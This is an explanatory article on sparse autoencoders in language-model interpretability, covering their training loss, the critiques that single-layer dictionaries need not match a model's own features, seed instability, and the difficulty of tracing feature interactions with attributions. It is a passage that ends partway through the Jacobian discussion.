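# Sparse autoencoders trained at a single point in a model, and what they miss about feature interactions and faithfulness

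## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why is it trained at one point in the model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs a larger network's internal activations by combining a few features from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs, use SAEs mostly on language models. They hope that a feature will represent something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script.

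An SAE usually learns from activations at one place in the model, such as the output of a single layer. Its training data don't include how the model computed those activations or what it does with them afterwards. This makes the method simple and fairly easy to scale, but it also makes it hard to tell how one feature produces another, or whether the features are part of the model's computation at all.

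### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From there on it carries one running vector per token, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

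$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step, layer normalisation. The MLP itself is $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector into a wider space, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate of that space, and $W_2$ maps the result back. Each coordinate of the wide space is a neuron. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

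After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Its prediction loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next.

An activation point is a place in the model where researchers record activation vectors. One example is the residual stream at a given depth. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector recorded there is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP parts. Researchers can also record a vector at the output of one MLP, which contains only that MLP's contribution.

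### Why single neurons are hard to read

Individual neurons are poor units to study because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and it is hard to tell from its activation what the model is representing.

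The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model has more features than the vectors carrying them have dimensions. The model's own features here are the variables that its later computation uses. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further directions must overlap with some of the others. This overlap causes interference, where a readout along one direction also picks up whatever is active along the directions that overlap with it.

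Sparsity reduces the error caused by interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, two variables stored in one dimension. Suppose one variable pushes a single number up and the other pushes it down. When only one is active, the sign shows which, and a ReLU recovers its value exactly. When both are active, they partly cancel and the readout is wrong. This happens less often as the variables become sparser, and the share of variance that the ReLU readout misses goes to zero. A linear readout misses at least half of each variable's variance, however sparse the variables are.

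Barez and colleagues stress that all this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues note that a model could keep its features at right angles to each other but tilted away from the neurons, so that every neuron mixes several features. Bricken and colleagues give another example without superposition, in which a single neuron is either on or off and four equally common contexts never occur together, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in the first two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, even though the neuron is harder to interpret. That result, together with failed attempts to train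 models with cleaner neurons, led the team to decompose an ordinary model after training instead.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The decomposition rests on an assumption, that an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is roughly a sum of a few directions out of a long list:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction of length one, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its strength on this input, and most strengths are zero. Finding such directions is called sparse dictionary learning, and neuroscientists used it in the 1990s to decompose natural images. Classical methods solve for the strengths of each vector separately, which is too slow for billions of vectors, so an SAE computes them with one learned formula instead.

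In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder computes the strengths and a decoder adds up the directions:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d.$$

Row $i$ of $W_e$ detects feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes. The full set of features is the dictionary, and it normally holds more features than $\mathbf{x}$ has numbers. Whatever the decoder fails to rebuild, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is the error term. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two bias vectors to minimise the average, over many activation vectors, of

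$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the strengths, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse, so *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing $\lambda$ as a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

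The sum of strengths is a workable substitute for the number of active features, which would be more natural to penalise but doesn't work with gradient descent. That number stays constant under almost every small change of the weights, so its derivative is zero. The directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ must also have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, leaving just as many features active.

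Bricken and colleagues' second reason for preferring this simple encoder to a stronger algorithm was that a very powerful one might recover variables from the activations that the model itself can't. Exact recovery of sparse variables is computationally intractable in general, and the model certainly doesn't do it. An encoder built much like one of the model's own MLPs should recover them about as well as the model does.

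To illustrate the loss, suppose three features share a two-dimensional space, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder rows are the same three vectors, the decoder bias is zero, each feature has an encoder bias of $-0.2$, and $\lambda = 0.4$. The activation to reconstruct is $\mathbf{x} = (2.0, 0.3)$.

- The encoder's products with $\mathbf{x}$ are $2.0$, $-0.96$ and $-1.44$. Adding the bias gives $1.8$, $-1.16$ and $-1.64$, and ReLU leaves $\mathbf{f} = (1.8, 0, 0)$.
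- The decoder returns $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = 1.8 \times (1, 0) = (1.8, 0)$, so the error term is $(0.2, 0.3)$.
- The loss is $0.2^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.13$ for the error plus $0.4 \times 1.8 = 0.72$ for the penalty, or $0.85$ in all.

Strengths of $2.225$ on the first feature and $0.375$ on the second reconstruct $(2.0, 0.3)$ exactly, but the penalty is then $0.4 \times 2.6 = 1.04$, so the sparser, less accurate answer has a lower loss. A strength of $1.8$ also has a lower loss than the more accurate $2.0$, for which the loss would be $0.89$. This second effect, in which the penalty reduces the strength of features that are plainly present, is called shrinkage.

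The TopK SAE avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Its encoder computes $\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})\big)$, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. The SAE is trained to minimise the reconstruction error. With $k = 1$ and no biases, the example above gives a strength of $2.0$ and a squared error of $0.09$.

### Judging a dictionary

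Researchers report two numbers with most SAE results. The first is L0, the average number of features active on a token. In a TopK SAE, the researcher sets L0 in advance by choosing $k$, and Barez and colleagues describe values from 32 to 150 as common.

The second is the increase in the model's prediction loss after replacement. The researcher runs the model up to the activation point, replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, runs the remaining layers, and compares the prediction loss with that of the untouched model. Bricken and colleagues divide this increase by the increase from setting the MLP's activations to zero. With 4,096 features, this ratio was 21%, so they describe 79% of the loss as recovered. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

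These percentages make the dictionary look better than it is. A model with a silenced MLP is a very weak baseline, and the same team got similarly high figures from transformers they trained from scratch with a small MLP. The last few per cent may also represent many missing features, since the team expects a long tail of rare features that each account for very little of the loss.

### From the 2023 papers to the dictionaries of 2026

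Two papers from autumn 2023 established the method for language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) built on an earlier report by Sharkey and colleagues and worked mainly on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They used a simpler SAE whose decoder matrix is the transpose of its encoder matrix, so each feature has the same direction for encoding and decoding.

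Cunningham and colleagues scored their features by having one language model describe a feature from sample texts and then predict, from the description alone, where else the feature would be active. The features scored higher on average than neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical decompositions, but the advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the final layer. They suggest that features in late layers may be best explained by their effect on the model's output, which the scoring procedure did not measure.

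Bricken and colleagues published a month later, using SAEs on the MLP activations of their one-layer transformer. They had explored SAEs, among other approaches, in parallel with Sharkey's team. One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron is this specific to Arabic script, and the one that tracks the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

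Shu and colleagues recount that within a year Anthropic had applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI had applied them to GPT-4. According to Barez and colleagues, by 2026 the version with the penalty on strengths serves mainly as a baseline. Most public dictionaries use one of two successors, TopK or JumpReLU. Llama Scope, a collection for Llama 3.1 8B, uses TopK. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 use JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature and passes a strength through unchanged if it exceeds the threshold. Batch TopK, a variant of TopK, sets one limit on active features for a whole batch, so that complicated tokens can use more of them. The newer types reconstruct better at the same L0, but Barez and colleagues caution that such gains do not reliably make a dictionary more useful.

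All of these SAEs are still trained at one activation point. Researchers now also train dictionaries that cover more of the model. Transcoders predict an MLP's output from its input, crosscoders use features shared by several layers, and cross-layer transcoders combine the two ideas.

### What the loss leaves out, and why

The only thing in the SAE loss that comes from the model is $\mathbf{x}$. The loss does not include the weights that computed $\mathbf{x}$, the weights that will act on it next, the activations at other layers, or the model's output. Because researchers shuffle the vectors before training, it also leaves out the surrounding text, except for whatever $\mathbf{x}$ already encodes about it. If someone replaced the weights in every layer after the activation point with random numbers, the stored vectors would be the same, and so would the loss and the dictionary. The model's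 prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces $\mathbf{x}$ does depend on those later layers, but in the standard method researchers use it only as a test after training.

Much of the reason for training an SAE at one point in the model is practical. Bricken and colleagues ran their transformer over 40 million stretches of text and saved the MLP activations of 250 tokens from each, which gave them 10 billion vectors. They then trained the SAE on batches of 8,192 vectors for a million steps without running the transformer again. The same stored vectors can be used for many training runs, which matters for a team that published the features of 90 dictionaries.

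Each training step also takes little compute, because the error signal passes back only through the SAE's own two matrices. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes the standard recipe as training on vectors from one fixed layer of a frozen base model. Since each dictionary needs only the vectors from its own activation point, a team can train dictionaries for different layers in parallel, or retrain one that came out badly without changing the others.

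Even a sparse autoencoder trained at a single point can be expensive to train. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron, for an MLP of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the model under study. If anything, this expense strengthens the case for keeping the rest of the model out of the training loop.

They also had a scientific reason. Training doesn't use a feature's effect on later computation, so that effect can serve afterwards as an independent check. When they set the Arabic feature to zero, the model gave lower probability to the Arabic-script tokens that followed. If the training loss had included the model's output, training itself would have produced some of this agreement between the feature's apparent meaning and its effect.

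The last reason is that Bricken and colleagues planned to find the right components first and then study circuits, the paths by which components act on one another and on the output. This plan assumes that units found without regard to circuits will be the right ones to build circuits from. The assumption is mild in a one-layer transformer, where little more than a linear map and the conversion to logits follows the MLP activations, so a feature's effect on the output follows almost directly from the weights. They acknowledged that this simplicity might make their results less likely to generalise to deeper models, though they took some reassurance from the interpretable features that others had found in such models. In a model with dozens of layers, every later attention and MLP step lies between a middle-layer feature and the output, and the SAE's loss includes none of those steps.

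## Can activations alone show which features the model uses?

Critics of SAEs trained at one point argue that activations alone can't reliably show which features the model uses. An SAE trained on one activation space finds the directions that describe those activations most compactly. The SAE loss doesn't force these directions to match the model's own features, the variables that its later computation uses. The same concern applies to any method that decomposes one layer in isolation, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most.

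One way to define the model's own features is to draw a graph of the whole model. Each feature is a node, and an edge joins two features if one helps to compute the other. The right decomposition is then the one that makes this graph simplest. By contrast, the features of the activations are those that encode the activation vectors in the fewest bits. The critics give four cases in which these two sets of features differ.

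### Unused curves and unused directions

Activations can contain structure from the data that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model computes some function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Every pair in its data lies on one complicated curve, but the model never learned this and treats the two numbers as unrelated. Its activations still trace the curve, perhaps in distorted form, and a dictionary trained on them will use some of its features to represent it. Real text contains far more regularities than a finite model can use, and because activations are transformed text, many of the unused regularities should remain in them.

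Even when the model does use a curve, the dictionary may divide it up wrongly. Suppose the curve winds through a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 features can approximate it by giving each feature a short stretch, so that only a few features are active at any point. The model's later layers might instead use 100 directions, which cover most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE does and a few important stretches more finely. Some of the SAE's features will resemble these directions, but most won't. Which stretches need finer resolution depends on what the later layers compute, and the SAE's training data don't include that. SAEs do divide up curves in practice. For example, one trained at the very start of GPT-2 small's residual stream finds such a set of features for a token's position in the text.

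An MLP that approximates $x^2$ shows how much of an activation space can be irrelevant. Suppose it has ten ReLU neurons, $h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i)$ for $i = 0, \dots, 9$, and the output is

$$\hat{y} = h_0 + 2h_1 + 2h_2 + \dots + 2h_9 .$$

This equals $x^2$ at every whole number from 0 to 10. At $x = 3$ the activations are $(3, 2, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and the output is $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. Activations of $(5, 1, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$ would also give 9. The output changes only when the activations move along the readout direction $(1, 2, \dots, 2)$, but as $x$ changes they also vary along several of the nine directions perpendicular to it. An SAE must reconstruct all of that variation, and its loss doesn't favour the readout direction. The derivative of the output with respect to the activations is the readout direction for every $x$, but it comes from the next step of the computation and can't be found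 from the activations alone.

In a network this small, a researcher would look at the output weights. That gets much harder if an MLP with 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons. The ten-dimensional subspaces have to overlap. Perhaps only one direction in each matters, and nobody knows in advance which functions to look for. An SAE would probably return several directions per function. Each would tend to be active on text related to its function, so it would look interpretable, but its connections to the next layer would be tangled and hard to interpret.

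### Colour, shape and the red square

The remaining case is about sparsity itself. A model represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Its later layers read colour and shape separately. Suppose that blue, red, square and circle each have a direction of length one, all perpendicular to one another, so that the activation for a red square is

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{d}_{\text{red}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{square}} .$$

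A dictionary that matches the model has those four directions as its features. A merged dictionary also has four features, but gives one to each object. Its red-square feature has the direction $\mathbf{m} = (\mathbf{d}_{\text{red}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$, where the division keeps the length at one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the red square exactly:

- With separate features, red and square are each active at strength 1. L0 is 2, and the sum of strengths (the L1 cost) is also 2.
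- With merged features, only red square is active, at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. L0 is 1 and the L1 cost is 1.41.

The loss is therefore $2\lambda$ for the dictionary that matches the model and $1.41\lambda$ for the one that doesn't. The second is lower for any positive $\lambda$, because changing $\lambda$ multiplies both losses by the same factor. An ordinary SAE encoder can compute the merged features. For example, an encoder row of $2\mathbf{m}$ with a bias of $-\sqrt{2}$ gives 1.41 on a red square and exactly zero on the other three objects. The loss of a TopK SAE isn't lower for the matching dictionary either. With $k = 1$, separate features miss half of the squared length of $\mathbf{x}$, while merged features miss nothing. With $k = 2$, both reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ perfectly, so their losses are equal.

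Merging colour and shape into single features also makes the model's later steps harder to describe. A step that uses redness depends on one feature in the separate dictionary and on two in the merged one. With ten colours and ten shapes, the merged dictionary needs 100 features instead of 20, and the same step depends on ten of them.

The critics also point out that SAEs don't always merge features. Suppose that three colours and three shapes are active at once, and that a merged feature switches on whenever both its colour and its shape are present. Nine merged features are then active, compared with six separate ones, so a well-tuned SAE should learn the separate features. With two colours and two shapes, four features are active either way. Which dictionary is sparser therefore depends on how many values tend to occur together, and that number need not be related to how later layers use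 the activation. A model might well use merged features where separate ones are sparser, because they make its next computation easier, and an SAE would then wrongly split them.

A researcher could design a method that prefers separate factors, but would first have to know that the model uses colour and shape separately, which the dictionary was supposed to reveal.

### Replies to the argument

Several researchers have replied that the method is still viable despite these problems. One argument is that researchers can test a feature after training by changing its strength and observing the output, as Bricken and colleagues did with their Arabic feature. This works very well in the $x^2$ example, because a change along any of the nine unused directions leaves the output the same.

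The intervention test works less well for the red square. Removing the merged feature from the activation takes away one unit of red and one unit of square, so everything downstream that depends on either will change, just as the label "red square" predicts. The merged feature therefore passes the test even though the model has no "red square" variable. The critics make a similar argument. They say that nobody knows what the ideal behaviour after an intervention is, and that a direction that merely overlaps with a true feature will also have effects. The merged direction here has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with red, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The critics accept that interventions give some evidence that a feature matters causally, but they argue that this evidence isn't enough to identify the model's features.

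A second reply is that a merged feature may still be informative. Someone who finds "red square" and "red circle" has learned that the model represents redness, and can add their effects to get the effect of red. On this view, a dictionary can be a good description of the model in human terms even if it doesn't match how the model itself combines features.

The critics answer that one could defend individual neurons in the same way. Neurons describe the activations with no error, and every feature of the model is a linear combination of them. They are unsatisfying because the researcher still has to work out which combinations the model uses. If an SAE's features also need reassembling with the help of later layers, most of that work remains. This seems right as an objection to calling SAE features the model's own. It is a weaker objection to using them only as a readable summary, because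 "red square" is much easier to read than a list of neuron activations.

A simpler defence is that a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction, so they are a sensible place to start. The critics don't claim to have a conclusive argument against this. Sparsity may be a good enough assumption to recover most features, leaving a few exceptions to fix later, or decomposing one layer at a time may be misleading. Thought experiments can't settle which is true, so what SAEs find in practice matters.

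### SAEs on random transformers

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so any readable feature in its activations must come from the text or the architecture. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and with the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that the vector no longer identified the token.

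The team scored 100 features from each SAE by how well a language model's description of a feature predicted where that feature was active, much as Cunningham and colleagues had. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model.

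An SAE can find structure in a model with random weights, probably because those weights preserve sparse structure already in the input. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)\mathbf{z}$, which has different directions but the same sparse coefficients. The SAE can recover this structure even if the model doesn't use it. In toy experiments, small random MLPs also seemed to make their inputs look sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or increasing sparsity matters more in transformers.

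Their result is about the scores, and they explicitly do not conclude that SAEs find nothing the model learned. The features did, however, become active on a wider variety of tokens in later layers of trained models, while in randomised models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The team also cites work on chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. So a readable feature could reflect learned computation or just a regularity of text, and the description score doesn't show which.

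In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. In one version, they kept every decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 against 0.72, which counts against the reply that interventions can sort good features from bad. However, a limit of 0.8 still lets each direction move considerably, so these SAEs were substantially trained.

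### Changing the seed or the training data

If an SAE recovered the model's features, training it again on the same model should give much the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

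Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the same MLP of Pythia 160M from different random seeds, shared only 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. For example, one SAE had a feature for definite articles and other words common in legal and formal text, with a description score of 0.91. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model uses.

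The overlap between seeds depends a good deal on the type of SAE. It was larger with an L1 penalty than with TopK, and it shrank as dictionaries grew. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares ordinary SAEs with end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, and reports that both were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute such earlier results to smaller dictionaries and ReLU encoders.

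In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. They compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test, and found that about 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% had a match in at most 5%. Deleting the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to be rare and to respond to word fragments or punctuation.

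The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they spanned a similar lower-dimensional subspace each time, so the features weren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features shared a two-dimensional plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane can be divided into sparse directions in many ways, and the starting weights seem to determine which one an SAE learns.

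Stability helps with the problem that Heap and colleagues found. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, even though description scores could still be high. But stability can't show that the model uses a feature. If merging colour and shape gives the lowest loss, "red square" should reappear with every seed, whether or not the model uses it.

The features an SAE finds also depend on its training text, though the model's own features shouldn't change with the text used to study it. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real dictionaries. All four SAE types they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most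 frequent. If that carries over to language models, a feature's chance of entering the dictionary depends heavily on how often the training text activates it. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite work by Cho and colleagues in which SAEs trained with different random seeds agreed more when the training text was generated by the model itself. One explanation is that outside text is partly unlike anything the model learned from.

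### Does the loss single out the true features?

These failures could have come from imperfect training, in which case better optimisation would fix them. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the trouble lies deeper. They assume the most favourable conditions, in which activations really are sparse sums of fixed directions and true features almost never occur together. Leaving out biases and any L1 penalty, the reconstruction loss is then zero exactly when

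$$\mathbf{w}_j = W_d\,\sigma(W_e \mathbf{w}_j) \quad \text{for every true feature direction } \mathbf{w}_j .$$

The condition requires the SAE to preserve each true direction, but it doesn't require any single SAE feature to match one. When the SAE has more features than there are true ones, many dictionaries satisfy the condition. Tang and colleagues give an example with a loss of about zero in which none of the dictionary's directions is a true feature. An L1 penalty or a tight limit on active features would rule out some of these solutions, but as the red square shows, it may also rule out the correct one.

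Training can also get stuck before the loss reaches zero. Tang and colleagues give an example with two true features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a two-feature SAE that keeps only the more strongly active feature on each input. The first SAE feature has encoder row $(1, 1)$ and decoder direction $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and the second is dead, meaning never active. For either input the SAE returns $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, with a squared error of $\tfrac12$, so the total error is 1. This decoder direction is the best for this encoder because it is the average of the two inputs, and an activation of 1 is the best for this decoder. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder therefore can't reduce the error, and the dead feature receives no training signal, so gradient descent stays at a solution where one feature responds to two unrelated things. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial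 minimum, and prove that one exists for every grouping of the true features that an encoder can realise and that puts at least two of them together.

How often training falls into these traps varies widely. On the team's own benchmark, with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE recovered 85% of them. A ReLU SAE recovered none, and its best matches had an average similarity of 0.21, not much above what random directions would give. Poor tuning may explain part of that, since in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments a ReLU SAE recovered the true features almost perfectly for a certain range of penalties. With real activations, the true features are unknown, so researchers can't tune an SAE against them.

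As a remedy, Tang and colleagues fix some of the SAE's features in advance to directions already known to be meaningful. This raised TopK recovery on the remaining features from 85% to 88%, but it requires knowledge from outside the activations.

The encoder also builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses the region where each feature is active. For a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the SAE can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from all others. A TopK feature is active when its pre-activation is among the k largest, which allows more flexible regions but works best when concepts differ in angle. TopK also uses the same number of features for every input, which implicitly assumes that every concept has the same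 number of dimensions.

Some concepts in language models break these assumptions. Days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, while other concepts seem to need only one dimension. In experiments with artificial data and real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs systematically missed concepts that didn't fit their encoder. They designed another encoder, SpaDE, for concepts that vary in dimension and don't have flat boundaries, and it found some that the others had missed. They advise matching the SAE to the way the model organises its concepts, but researchers are usually still trying to discover that organisation.

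Information from the rest of the model could help show which features it uses. End-to-end SAEs get some of this information from the model's output, and other researchers hope to decompose the weights directly. Recording activations in more places may not be enough. For example, if an MLP only rotates the plane containing a curve that the model doesn't use, the curve is present both before and after the MLP, and a transcoder or crosscoder can devote features to it just as an SAE would.

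## Why is it hard to trace how one feature produces another?

Even if a dictionary contained the model's own features, a researcher would still have to find out how the model computes one feature from others. SAEs trained at single points don't show this directly.

"Feature interaction" can mean two things. Features can combine within one activation vector, so that two features active together mean something neither means alone. A feature at one layer can also help cause a feature at a later layer. Circuits consist of causal links between layers, so a method that only describes combinations within a vector doesn't help find them.

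### Features that combine within one vector

In an ordinary SAE, each feature contributes the same direction regardless of which other features are active. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too simple for a concept like "Starbucks", which is more than "star" plus "coffee". An ordinary SAE can give Starbucks its own feature, but then the dictionary doesn't show how the concept relates to its parts. If the SAE uses the star and coffee features instead, it can't distinguish the company from a text that involves both stars and coffee.

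PolySAE keeps the usual encoder and adds products of feature strengths to the decoder:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + A\mathbf{f} + \lambda_2 B(\mathbf{f} \otimes \mathbf{f}) + \lambda_3 \Gamma(\mathbf{f} \otimes \mathbf{f} \otimes \mathbf{f}).$$

Here $\mathbf{f} \otimes \mathbf{f}$ is the list of all products $f_i f_j$, and $B$ has a direction for each pair. The last term does the same for triples. The coefficients $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are learned during training, and if both are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE.

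A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE therefore compresses the strengths into a short list of weighted sums, then squares and cubes those. Suppose one of the sums is $u = f_{\text{star}} + f_{\text{coffee}}$. Its square is

$$u^2 = f_{\text{star}}^2 + 2 f_{\text{star}} f_{\text{coffee}} + f_{\text{coffee}}^2,$$

and the middle term is nonzero only when both features are active. About 64 sums capture most of the interactions that the method finds, and on GPT-2 small the whole addition costs 3% more parameters.

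Koromilas and colleagues tested this on four language models and three SAE types. Reconstruction error stayed about the same. Probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a labelled property of the text from the features, had F1 scores about 8% higher on average. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. The learned interaction weights had almost no correlation with how often features occur together (0.06), which suggests that the product terms do more than record co-occurrence. The covariance of ordinary SAE features correlated strongly with co-occurrence (0.82), which is unsurprising because covariance itself measures how features vary together.

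None of this shows how the model computes its activations. The PolySAE loss, like that of an ordinary SAE, is computed from a single activation vector. The model may well have produced its Starbucks direction by recognising the word's tokens in an early MLP, without multiplying a star feature by a coffee feature. PolySAE's product would describe the resulting vector equally well either way.

### What lies between two SAEs

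To look for causal links, a researcher might train one SAE on the vector $\mathbf{h}$ that enters an MLP and another on the MLP's output. Neuron $n$ computes $\sigma(\mathbf{w}_n \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_n)$ and writes the result along a direction $\mathbf{v}_n$. An earlier feature with strength $f_i$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ adds $f_i\,(\mathbf{w}_n \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$ to the neuron's input. This is zero only if $\mathbf{w}_n$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are perpendicular, so one feature usually affects many neurons.

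The later SAE has an encoder row $\mathbf{e}'_j$ for its feature $j$. Before the encoder's own ReLU, the strength of that feature is

$$p'_j = \sum_n (\mathbf{e}'_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_n)\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_n \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_n) + \text{constant}.$$

In GPT-2 small this sum has 3,072 terms, one per neuron. Because of the nonlinearity $\sigma$, the effect of feature $i$ on a neuron's output depends on what the other features and the first SAE's error term add to that neuron's input. Without $\sigma$, the connection between two features would be a single fixed number, calculated from the weights.

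SAE features are usually dense combinations of neurons, so explaining how one feature produces another may mean accounting for an infeasible number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes this as the main obstacle to tracing circuits with SAEs. Training the two features' SAEs does nothing to reduce the number of neurons involved.

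Placing both SAEs on the residual stream doesn't avoid the MLP. The residual stream also carries features forward, so some strong links will only connect a feature to its own copy one layer later. This duplication is part of the motivation for crosscoders.

### Attribution and the Jacobian

Since nobody can read thousands of neurons for every pair of features, researchers summarise the link with a single number, an attribution. A common choice multiplies the earlier feature's strength by the derivative of the later one:

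$$\text{attribution of } i \text{ to } j = f_i \,\frac{\partial f'_j}{\partial f_i}.$$

The derivative measures how fast $f'_j$ would change if $f_i$ changed slightly. These derivatives form a table called the Jacobian, with a row for each later feature and a column for each earlier one. For two dictionaries of 32,768 features each, the Jacobian has about a billion entries on every token, but few matter. If 50 features are active in each dictionary, at most 2,500 attributions can be nonzero, because an inactive earlier feature has strength zero and an inactive later feature is normally far enough below its threshold that a tiny change has no effect.

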